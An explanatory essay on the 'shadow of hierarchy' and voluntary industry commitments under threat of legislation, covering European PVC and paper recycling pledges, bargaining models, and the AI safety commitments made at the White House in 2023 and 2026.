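# The "shadow of hierarchy" and voluntary AI commitments under threat of regulation

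## What the shadow of hierarchy means and what the 2008 studies found

The "shadow of hierarchy" is a political science term for the prospect that the state will legislate or intervene if an industry fails to regulate itself or keep its word. The related argument is that companies make and keep voluntary promises because they expect something worse if they do not. This bears on artificial intelligence because much of what AI developers have promised about safety is voluntary. Developers made commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2026, when the law that might have compelled them had not passed, and in the European Union they can sign a Code of Practice backed by a law in force. However, the evidence for the argument comes from older industries, chiefly plastic and paper manufacturing.

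### The terms and where the phrase comes from

"Hierarchy" here means binding decisions by legislatures and executives, not ranks inside a company. Its counterpart is rule-making within a single industry, outside the normal legislative route, with varying state involvement. In self-regulation, companies or their associations set the rules without the state, as when an industry signs a voluntary agreement and perhaps hires an outside body to certify the results. In regulated self-regulation, private actors make the rules within a framework set by legislation. In co-regulation, public authorities and private actors make the rules together.

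These definitions largely follow Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Public Policy*. They describe the shadow as something that can consist of inducements as well as threats. A company's response to a threat depends on how likely legislators are to act and on what they would do.

The phrase "shadow of hierarchy" goes back to the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, though writers on regulation often credit Héritier and Lehmkuhl with the idea. Scharpf worked on how parties reach agreement when a higher authority could impose a result on them. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, started from the observation that the modern world shows more coordination than community, market and hierarchy can explain. Negotiation accounts for part of the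 rest, and people negotiate differently when someone above them can end the talks with an order. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, used the phrase in a German subtitle a year before the special issue appeared. Héritier and Lehmkuhl added a common question for a set of case studies and a theory to go with it.

In the theory, a principal hands a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. Here the government is the principal and the industry is the agent. A government may hand over a task because it lacks the expertise or the time, or because it wants a policy to outlast the next election. But it may pick the wrong agent, and the agent may shirk. No contract can cover every case, and there may be no written contract at all, since a government can simply tolerate what an industry does for itself. The government therefore needs ways to control the agent. It can inspect the agent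 constantly, rely on outsiders to report problems, withhold money or threaten a new law.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl therefore expected more control to reduce shirking and improve performance. They expected technical complexity to make control harder, and they thought an agent answering to several principals who want different things would find it easier to rewrite the bargain in its own favour. They used "performance" to mean only the decisions an arrangement produced and the first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff, and excluded long-term changes in behaviour.

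### A question with mixed answers

The introduction leaves open whether industry-level arrangements work by themselves or need the shadow of hierarchy, and the studies that follow reach different conclusions.

Two of the 2008 studies suggest that cooperative governance needs a shadow of hierarchy to work well. Burkard Eberlein studied the Florence Energy Forum, where regulators and private companies worked out rules for Europe's energy market. He found that the European Commission never gave up the threat of legislative or executive action, which it used to break deadlocks. Stijn Smismans studied the European social dialogue, in which employers' associations and trade unions negotiate labour agreements. The dialogue had always depended heavily on the shadow of hierarchy, and Smismans judged its current form to be "not-too-effective governance in the absence of government". A study of securities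 regulation partly points the other way. The Commission had only limited control over the committee of national regulators that advised it, yet the reform still sped up financial legislation, as intended.

The clearest exception is the study of competition policy by Lehmkuhl, one of the special issue's two editors. Here the Commission is the agent, and the governments of the member states are its principals. The Commission issued more and more guidelines, codes and other documents without legal force, partly to get round those governments, and the European courts supported it. Policy became more effective, but Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the shadow of hierarchy was not the reason. The Commission was trying to keep its principals from reducing its powers.

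### PVC and paper

The special issue's evidence on private industry comes from a single study, *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), first released under the same title as a European University Institute working paper (Héritier and Eckert, 2007). The study draws on 46 interviews and covers two industries with a waste problem, the paper industry and the makers of PVC (the plastic in window frames, pipes and cables). Both problems were so technical that public officials needed the industry's knowledge to deal with them.

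The study separates emergence, when an industry makes a promise, from implementation, when it carries the promise out. People who discuss voluntary commitments tend to confuse the two. Héritier and Eckert had six cases of emergence, because they followed each of the two industries at EU level, in Germany and in the United Kingdom. They had two cases of implementation, one for each industry.

Their main expectation about how voluntary commitments emerge was that industries make them when threatened with legislation, and the cases largely bore this out. The European PVC industry faced the prospect of a new law. The industry's own later account supports this. According to Pollution Solutions' *Vinyl 2010*, producers knew by the late 1990s that worries about additives and waste might turn into "damaging regulation", and in 2000 they set themselves ten-year targets. The European paper industry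 faced a vaguer threat, the possibility that legislators would tighten existing rules, with no particular new law in prospect, but it still made a commitment.

British PVC producers were an exception. They acted under pressure from campaign groups, with no law in prospect. Héritier and Eckert also asked whether such groups can bring about a promise, and found that campaigns mattered for PVC but not for paper. A threat of legislation was therefore the usual trigger in these six cases, but an industry whose product has a bad reputation can have other reasons to act.

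Results on implementation were less consistent. The PVC industry's pledge, run by the organisation Vinyl 2010, aimed to recycle 200,000 tonnes a year of PVC discarded by consumers and builders by 2010. It was still far short of that target in 2005, with 38,800 tonnes, and in 2006, with about 83,000. The paper industry promised a 56% recycling rate by 2005 and achieved it.

Profit explains the difference better than government control, which was weak in both industries. Brussels did not strictly monitor either one, impose penalties or give the pledges official recognition, which might have served as a reward. Recycling paper was profitable, so companies had a reason to do it whether or not anyone was watching. Recycling PVC mostly was not, and nothing replaced the missing profit. Héritier and Eckert found that campaign groups could not make up for it by acting as monitors. The groups had helped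 to bring about the PVC promise, but they lost interest once it was made.

Once legislators have secured a voluntary commitment by threatening a law, they see less need for the law. Compliance then depends on continued pressure or on the commitment being good business. Héritier and Eckert, in the abstracts of both versions of their paper, call the control that remains after a law has been averted a "weak" shadow of hierarchy, while the introduction to the special issue in one place calls it absent. The difference matters for judging how much pressure is enough, but two cases are too few to settle it.

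The threat of legislation was weak partly because the Commission was divided. Its enterprise and environment departments both wanted less PVC waste but disagreed about how to achieve it. The enterprise department thought self-regulation by industry desirable, while the environment department would have preferred legislation. An industry that can see this split has good reason to doubt that a law will follow if it falls short. Héritier and Lehmkuhl counted the case as confirmation that conflict among principals weakens their control over the agent.

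### How Vinyl 2010 ended

Héritier and Eckert judged that the PVC pledge lacked efficacy, but they wrote when it had about three years left to run, and what followed looks quite different.

| Year | Post-consumer PVC recycled (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 38,800 |
| 2006 | 83,000 |
| 2007 | 149,500 |
| 2008 | 194,950 |
| 2009 | 190,324 |
| 2010 | 260,842 |

The figure for 2007 is from Building's *80% increase in 2007 European PVC recycling* (2008). Those for 2008 to 2010 are from Vinyl 2010's *Progress Report 2011* (2011), in which the organisation said it had exceeded its target. It also reported cutting the use of lead additives by 76%, against a goal of 50%, though full compliance with the industry's charters for cleaner production reached only 90%.

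Whether the industry met its recycling target depends on which waste is counted. In the original text, the industry promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes on top of what it had recycled in 1999 and any recycling that EU law came to require. Vinyl 2010 put the total at 240,000 tonnes, which the industry exceeded by about 21,000 tonnes. The accounting firm KPMG checked the tonnages, but it used Vinyl 2010's own definition of the waste that qualified.

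The industry also extended the pledge of 2000 from the fifteen countries then in the EU to 25 and later 27, without raising the target. IEMA's *PVC Performance in Europe* (2007) remarked that this "effectively diluted" the target. According to the tables in the final report, recyclers in the newer member states accounted for 32,294 tonnes in 2010. Without them the total falls to about 228,500 tonnes, which is short of the target. That subtracts too much, though, because Germany was the main source of the waste that Czech and Slovak plants processed. If a little over three fifths of the Czech and Slovak tonnage began as waste in the original fifteen countries, the target was still met, but the published figures don't show whether that much did.

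Recyclers who joined the industry's network that year contributed 32,297 tonnes. This number is close to the previous figure by coincidence, and the two overlap because some of the new recyclers were Polish and Czech. Some of these firms may well have been recycling PVC before they joined, in which case signing them up raised the count without raising the amount of plastic recycled. The industry met its target by its own count, but the margin was smaller than the uncertainty about what belonged in the total.

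Even by the lowest count, recycling more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, which a reader of the 2008 article would not have expected. The reasons for the rise matter more to the theory than the exact total. When the pledge was reviewed at its midpoint, Letsrecycle reported in *“Limited progress” in European PVC recycling effort* that Germany's ban on landfilling untreated waste was one of the main causes of the increase. Alfons Buekens, chairman of the pledge's monitoring committee, regretted that many other countries had made so little progress in keeping waste out of landfill. By 2010 Germany supplied 36% of the tonnage recorded by the industry's main recycling scheme. Britain came second, and Vinyl 2010 itself partly credited higher landfill taxes and stricter policies on the reuse of materials there. It also reported that the higher price of new PVC had helped recyclers in Spain and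 Portugal recover. The pledge caused none of these changes. They made dumping more expensive and recycled material more valuable, which moved PVC some way towards the position that paper had been in from the start.

The industry also spent its own money, about €6.6 million in 2010, mostly on the scheme that kept recyclers supplied with waste. It may have kept paying because the threat of regulation had not faded entirely. Officials from both Commission departments sat on the monitoring committee, along with members of the European Parliament, trade unionists, a consumer representative and the industry's own managers. In 2010 the industry also needed regulators to grant an exemption from the EU's limit on cadmium, a toxic metal present in old window frames. Without the exemption, much recycled PVC would have been unsaleable. Buekens called the recycling target "vital for the credibility of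 the Voluntary Commitment", and the industry had reason to want that credibility while its request was before the Commission. This explanation is inferred from the timing, and no study has tested it.

Later history shows that the study's verdict that PVC self-regulation did not work came too early. Its account of what drives performance holds up better, since the improvement coincided with binding waste law, better prices and, probably, a continuing need for the regulators' goodwill. Nobody can say how much PVC the industry would have recycled without the pledge.

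The industry also chose the target itself. European manufacturers used about 5.4 million tonnes of PVC resin in 2010, so the recycled amount was under 5% of a single year's consumption. The comparison is rough, because PVC products last for decades and much less PVC becomes waste each year than is used, but it shows that meeting the target is little evidence that the target was ambitious. In 2011 the industry signed a successor pledge to recycle 800,000 tonnes a year by 2020, and it reported 771,313 tonnes for 2019. As Interplas Insights' *VinylPlus reaches new record for EU PVC recycling in 2012* (2013) noted, the new programme also counted some factory waste and some waste that the law already covered, so its totals cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

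### The popular version

In most of the cases in the 2008 study of industry, companies promised to regulate themselves because they feared a law. Once the promise had removed the threat of a law, that fear did little to make them keep the promise. This finding has firmer support than the rule of thumb that others have drawn from the 2008 work, that self-regulation works mainly under threat of intervention. That rule goes well beyond the evidence. The study covers two sectors, both in Europe and both with a recycling problem. Its six cases of self-regulation emerging are not independent, because the German and British companies belonged to the same industries that made the European promises. Only two cases test whether companies keep their promises, and the one that plainly succeeded in time was paper, where control was weak and recycling was profitable.

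## How a threat of legislation leads companies to make and keep promises

In the cases that Héritier and Eckert studied, a threat of legislation usually came before a promise. Since the 1990s, economists have also studied how large a promise a given threat can produce. Segerson and Miceli modelled the bargain between a regulator and a polluting company in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), which was followed by their journal article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, the regulator offers the company a voluntary agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature may pass a law or do nothing.

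The company accepts if the agreement would cost it no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the company will accept an agreement that costs up to 40. If the chance is 10%, the limit is 10. The company does not have to be public-spirited, or even think the law is likely to pass.

### Bargaining, delay and lobbying

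The rule gives the most a company will accept, but the company may end up promising far less. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, illustrates the gap with an example. Removing a unit of pollution costs a cement company 20 under a law and 10 if the company can choose its own method. The benefit to society of removing *a* units is 100*a* − *a*²/2, so each further unit is worth slightly less than the one before. The best law would require 80 units and cost the company 1,600. If that law has a 50% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is 800, so it will agree to remove up to 80 units by its own method, which would also cost 800.

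The regulator has a limit too. The law would bring society a net benefit of 3,200, which at even odds is worth 1,600. Removing 20 units voluntarily brings the same 1,600, so the regulator should refuse anything less. (The notes print answers half this size, which do not follow from their own formulas.)

Any agreement between 20 and 80 units therefore leaves neither side worse off than waiting for the legislature. Under the same threat, a regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 80 units, while a company that can make one gives up only 20. If the chance of a law falls to 25%, the range drops to about 9 to 40 units. Segerson and Miceli found more generally that agreements are usually more demanding when a law is more likely. They also found that a sufficiently likely law makes the socially best outcome possible without guaranteeing it. In the cement example, that outcome is 90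 units, and the company will consider it only if the chance of a law is at least 56%.

A threat of legislation is weaker when the law is further away, much as it is when the law is less likely to pass. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a cost of 100 that is five years away is worth about 62 today, so a 40% chance of it would lead the company to accept a promise costing up to about 25. The basic rule also treats the chance of a law as fixed, though companies can lobby to reduce it. If lobbying cuts the chance from 40% to 20%, the largest promise the company would accept falls by half.

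### When companies believe a threat

Companies know that legislators may prefer to drop a threatened law, because passing one takes time and political effort. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses game theory and ten case studies to examine what makes such threats work. In this account, legislators threaten to pass the law if companies do not change their conduct, and also promise to leave it alone if they do. The threat can be believable because legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for carrying out threats, or are angry enough to act even when it no longer suits them.

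Halfteck also objected to threats that work. When a legislator gets what he wants by threatening a law, he does not need a majority for it, the president cannot veto it, and courts have no statute to review. Halfteck concluded that in the long run the damage to democratic government outweighs what threats achieve, and preferred laws that legislators pass openly but that take effect later and lapse under set conditions. The case studies cannot establish that the damage is greater, since that depends on weighing constitutional harm against better conduct by companies, but the procedural objection holds without that comparison.

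Halfteck's analysis, the bargaining model and the trouble with the PVC pledge together suggest five conditions for a credible threat:

- the power to act, meaning the legal authority and the votes to impose a rule;
- the will to act, including after public attention has moved elsewhere;
- agreement among those who must act, which the two Commission departments lacked over PVC;
- the ability to detect a broken promise;
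- a cost the company would feel if the law came.

The first three factors determine how likely the law is, and the last determines how much it matters. Detection matters because if officials cannot tell whether a company keeps its promises, the law is equally likely either way, and the company gains nothing by keeping them.

### Free riding

A threat of legislation usually applies to a whole industry, so companies may break their promises even when they all believe the threat. Suppose six companies have each promised safety measures costing 10, and a law would cost each of them 100. A company that breaks its promise saves 10 but raises the chance of a law by five percentage points. It therefore loses 5 in expectation and comes out 5 ahead, while the other five companies each lose 5. Since all six face the same choice, all six break their promises. The chance of a law then rises by thirty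 points, so each company saves 10 but loses 30 in expectation.

Segerson and Miceli found that free riding of this kind can make a voluntary agreement less likely to be reached. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traced the problem to the whole industry often bearing the cost when self-regulation fails. In the example, the remedy is a penalty on the company responsible. A penalty above 5 would be enough if every breach were detected, and one above 10 would be enough if half were.

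Some cooperation can survive without such a penalty. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must reach a joint target to avoid an emissions tax. They found that a group of companies would still have reason to take part while others stayed out. Companies in the group have a reason to stay because one more departure could trigger the tax. In the six-company example, each breach adds the same small risk, so no single company's decision is ever decisive.

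### Evidence from chemicals and air pollution

The American chemical industry came close to running an experiment in self-regulation without penalties. Public opinion had turned against the industry during the 1980s, especially after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

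King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions reports that companies must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers.

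Responsible Care members improved no faster than non-members. In the main regressions they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies or facilities, and King and Lenox advised caution about calling the effect negative. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused, which only a comparison with non-members would reveal.

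King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful and described the federal nuclear regulator behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of regulation may help explain the difference, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, either of which would make cooperation easier. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also need impartial checks on compliance.

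Chemical companies were subject to extensive environmental law throughout, but Responsible Care lacked a penalty tied to its own codes, so its failure is weak evidence of how a threat of new legislation would have worked. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, came closer to that question. They studied when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance at American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had a poor record of compliance.

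Facilities were also more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits the theory poorly. Short and Toffel's explanation is that companies that choose to regulate themselves may come to see it as the right thing to do, and threats can undermine that motivation. Selection may also play a part, because a threat will draw additional promises from companies that never wanted to make them and may be less likely to keep them.

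The usual view is more favourable to threats. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that several scholars think voluntary schemes are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* describes research in which the threat of regulation cut emissions significantly and voluntary commitments had little effect. These findings are compatible, because a company may cut pollution for fear of a law and still treat its formal pledge as a gesture. Close inspection does not depend on how willing the company was at first, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

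### Objections to the theory

A promise that companies keep may still protect the public less than the law it prevented. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that act early to discourage citizens from campaigning for a law. If a law would be worth 50 to citizens and the campaign for it would cost them 20, voluntary measures worth 30 would leave the law only 20 to add, no more than the cost of the campaign. Citizens would then have no reason to campaign, and would get measures worth 30 instead of a law worth 50.

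Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's own reply is that citizens also save the cost of the campaign. They would have had 30 left after winning the law, so they lose nothing, and the companies gain. This works if citizens can judge what the voluntary measures are worth and if companies keep carrying them out after the campaign has dissolved. The PVC case casts doubt on the second assumption, since campaign groups lost interest once they had a promise. A regulator can also bargain badly, as when the cement company gets away with 20 units instead of 80.

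Some companies volunteer because they expect a law and want to influence its terms. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium company Alcoa decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. Alcoa wanted any law that handed out emissions permits to take account of past progress, which would have made its own voluntary cuts of 22.5% since 1990 more valuable.

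Another difficulty is that some states are too weak to threaten anybody. In *Governance Without a State* (2010), Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse asked what could replace the shadow of hierarchy in such places. Foreign governments and international organisations can apply pressure instead. Companies may also provide order themselves, because disorder would ruin their business or because they care about the norms of the communities they belong to. The argument matters for rich countries too, because even a strong government can lack the expertise or the votes to regulate a particular industry.

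The last objection is that reputation or profit may explain behavior usually credited to the threat of legislation. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or unsafe. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, showed how a company might act without any threat. A food producer will adopt a safety system voluntarily if the extra sales and goodwill, plus the reduction in expected losses from contamination, at least equal the cost. If the system brings in 4 in extra sales and cuts the chance of a loss of 200 from 5% to 2%, it is worth 10 to the company. The incentive depends largely on whether customers and producers judge the risk correctly.

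However, profit and threats can work together, as they do in Segerson's model. If keeping a promise costs a company 30 and returns 20 through sales and lower liability, the threat only has to be worth 10. Paper recycling needed almost no threat, while PVC recycling needed a much stronger one than it had. This makes the theory harder to test, because a kept promise is evidence that the threat worked only if keeping it would have lost the company money without the threat.

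### Commitments in a race to develop AI

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies game theory directly to AI companies. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions throughout, which costs money and slows it down, or skip them and, in the main example, move one and a half times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

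At that speed, a risk above about 78% makes precautions worthwhile for each developer. Below about 33%, the developers do better on average by skipping them. Between those levels, both would be better off if both took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. Han and colleagues let developers promise each other to take precautions before the race begins. A promise binds only if both make it. If one developer then breaks it, its partner or an outside institution slows that developer down. A developer that makes no promise faces no penalty, but a partner who was willing to commit will usually skip precautions in response, so the developer gains no lead by refusing.

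Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever does well. When commitments were available, careful developers who punished those who broke them did best in the lower part of the middle range of risk, and developers who were careful without any agreement did best at higher risks. At low risk, developers openly took risks. Punishing all risk-taking, by contrast, could suppress it even where it was beneficial in the model, which is the "over-regulation" in the paper's title. When punishing was expensive for the partner, some developers made promises and broke them.

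These results depend on a narrow idea of harm, in which a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but doesn't hurt the public. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can be a risk worth taking in the model. If losses to outsiders were included, the range in which skipping precautions is best for everyone would shrink or disappear. The model also assumes that a partner or institution notices a broken promise and reliably punishes it. It leaves out legislatures, whose members may be unwilling to act or unable to agree, and lobbying by developers.

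## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 and the threat behind them

Leading AI developers made safety promises at the White House in 2023 and again in 2026. No federal law required the promises either time, but in 2023 the president was promising to pursue a law, while in 2026 the president opposed one.

### Eight promises and a plan to legislate

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments:

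- to test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders;
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work;
- to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying them;
- to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images;
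- to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
- to research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help workers, students and citizens adapt to it.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the commitments did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

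The Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step towards regulation. The White House's *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments were meant to address risks immediately, before a longer push to get Congress to pass laws. In September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

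Officials were vaguer about what would happen to a company that broke its commitments. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact outline of how it could hold companies to account, although its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use every lever the federal government had. A company could expect some regulation, but it could not tell what the rules would cost or whether breaking a commitment would bring them sooner.

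Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and Wang and colleagues count it among the mandatory requirements governments have placed on AI companies. Congress passed no general law on AI safety, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Nobody undid the voluntary commitments, and by their own terms they still applied because no federal rules had replaced them, but the threat of regulation behind them had mostly gone.

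Companies kept making promises after the rescission, which suggests that the threat of American regulation was not their only reason for making them. About three weeks later, governments and companies met in Paris for a summit on AI. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, described a rush of new or updated safety frameworks there from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others. The summit may have prompted them, and the companies still had governments to impress, since the EU had already passed its AI Act. Wildeford thought that voluntary commitments carry an implicit threat of public outrage and government action, but only while people pay attention, and that companies can withdraw with few immediate consequences. Google, for example, had just dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

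### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators, one of which was whether the company took steps to protect children. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

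The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored nothing. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of a possible 15 points.

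A company can score low without having broken its commitments. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its models. Some companies that scored zero on model weights mostly do not develop models, which Wang and colleagues treat as a fault in the commitments.

High scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. Companies could earn points for things they would have done anyway, and the automated part of the search went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first promises. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that never signed, so they could not make the kind of comparison that exposed the weakness of the chemical industry's programme. They found that early signatories tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But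 the Forum's six members were all among the first seven companies to sign, and they included some of the richest and most closely watched in the industry. Their size or prominence could explain both why they signed early and why they scored better.

The study provides even less evidence about the effect of a threat, because its data end three weeks before the rescission. A better test would score the same companies again on what they did in 2025 and 2026, alongside developers that never signed. If the federal threat had kept companies to their promises, the signatories should have kept fewer of them after January 2025. State and European rules would still complicate the comparison.

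Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about progress. They recommended more precise wording, commitments suited to each kind of company, and evidence that outsiders can check, such as a report six months after signing.

### The Joint Commitment of 2026

The second set of promises followed the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which set off a new push for AI safety and led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives signed for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

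The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor and to have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the commitments. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The signatories added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", which acknowledges the possibility of a law but does not threaten one.

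Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first signatories of 2023, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Stan also relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Citing a source familiar with the matter, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to the same dinner, the week before the signing.

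The accord is narrower than the commitments of 2023, but an outsider could check it more easily. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies and agreed the first ones, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

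The public will soon be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor finds. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

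Wheeler's complaint roughly matches what Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model would predict. When a law is unlikely, a company will agree only to a promise that requires little of it, and if it largely sets the terms itself, the promise can require very little. Another possible explanation for the commitments is public opinion, since the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. British PVC producers also made their promise under public pressure, with no law in prospect.

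### The bill that failed the same day

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

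Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The outcome therefore doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Cruz argued that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He is working on a rival bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

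Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. When asked about rules, he praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review. Héritier and Eckert had described how a voluntary promise can make a law seem less necessary, and Johnson used the accord in much that way within hours of the meeting. This does not show that the accord changed his mind. Duball reports that he also said technology had made the House's earlier task force report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

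### Whether companies should believe the threat

Congress has the legal power to regulate AI developers but has lacked the will to do so and agreement on how. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, a Speaker willing to bring it to the House floor and a president willing to sign it. Duball reported in September that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House also unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" on the day of the accord, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

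Asked that day why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", Roll Call reports. He also told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Rugaber and colleagues. The accord leaves room for a later law, but these remarks gave companies little reason to expect Trump to push for one.

The congressional calendar also weakens the threat of legislation. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would give companies more time to lobby.

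Detection of broken commitments also remains weak. Under the terms Rugaber and colleagues describe, a committee of the company's own board reviews the auditors' reports. Legislators will not know whether the company is keeping its commitments unless the company or the auditors share the findings.

Still, the threat is arguably growing. In 2023 officials spoke of bipartisan legislation in general terms, whereas by September 2026 senators were arguing about the powers of a particular board. Warner said every member he had talked to, from either party, thought Congress needed to act. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory pre-release testing on national security grounds and planned a bill on the liability of AI companies. Cruz and Thune's involvement in the rival bill matters more, because they control much of what reaches a vote in the Senate. Another incident could also speed up legislation.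 Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to return early if an AI catastrophe occurred before the election.

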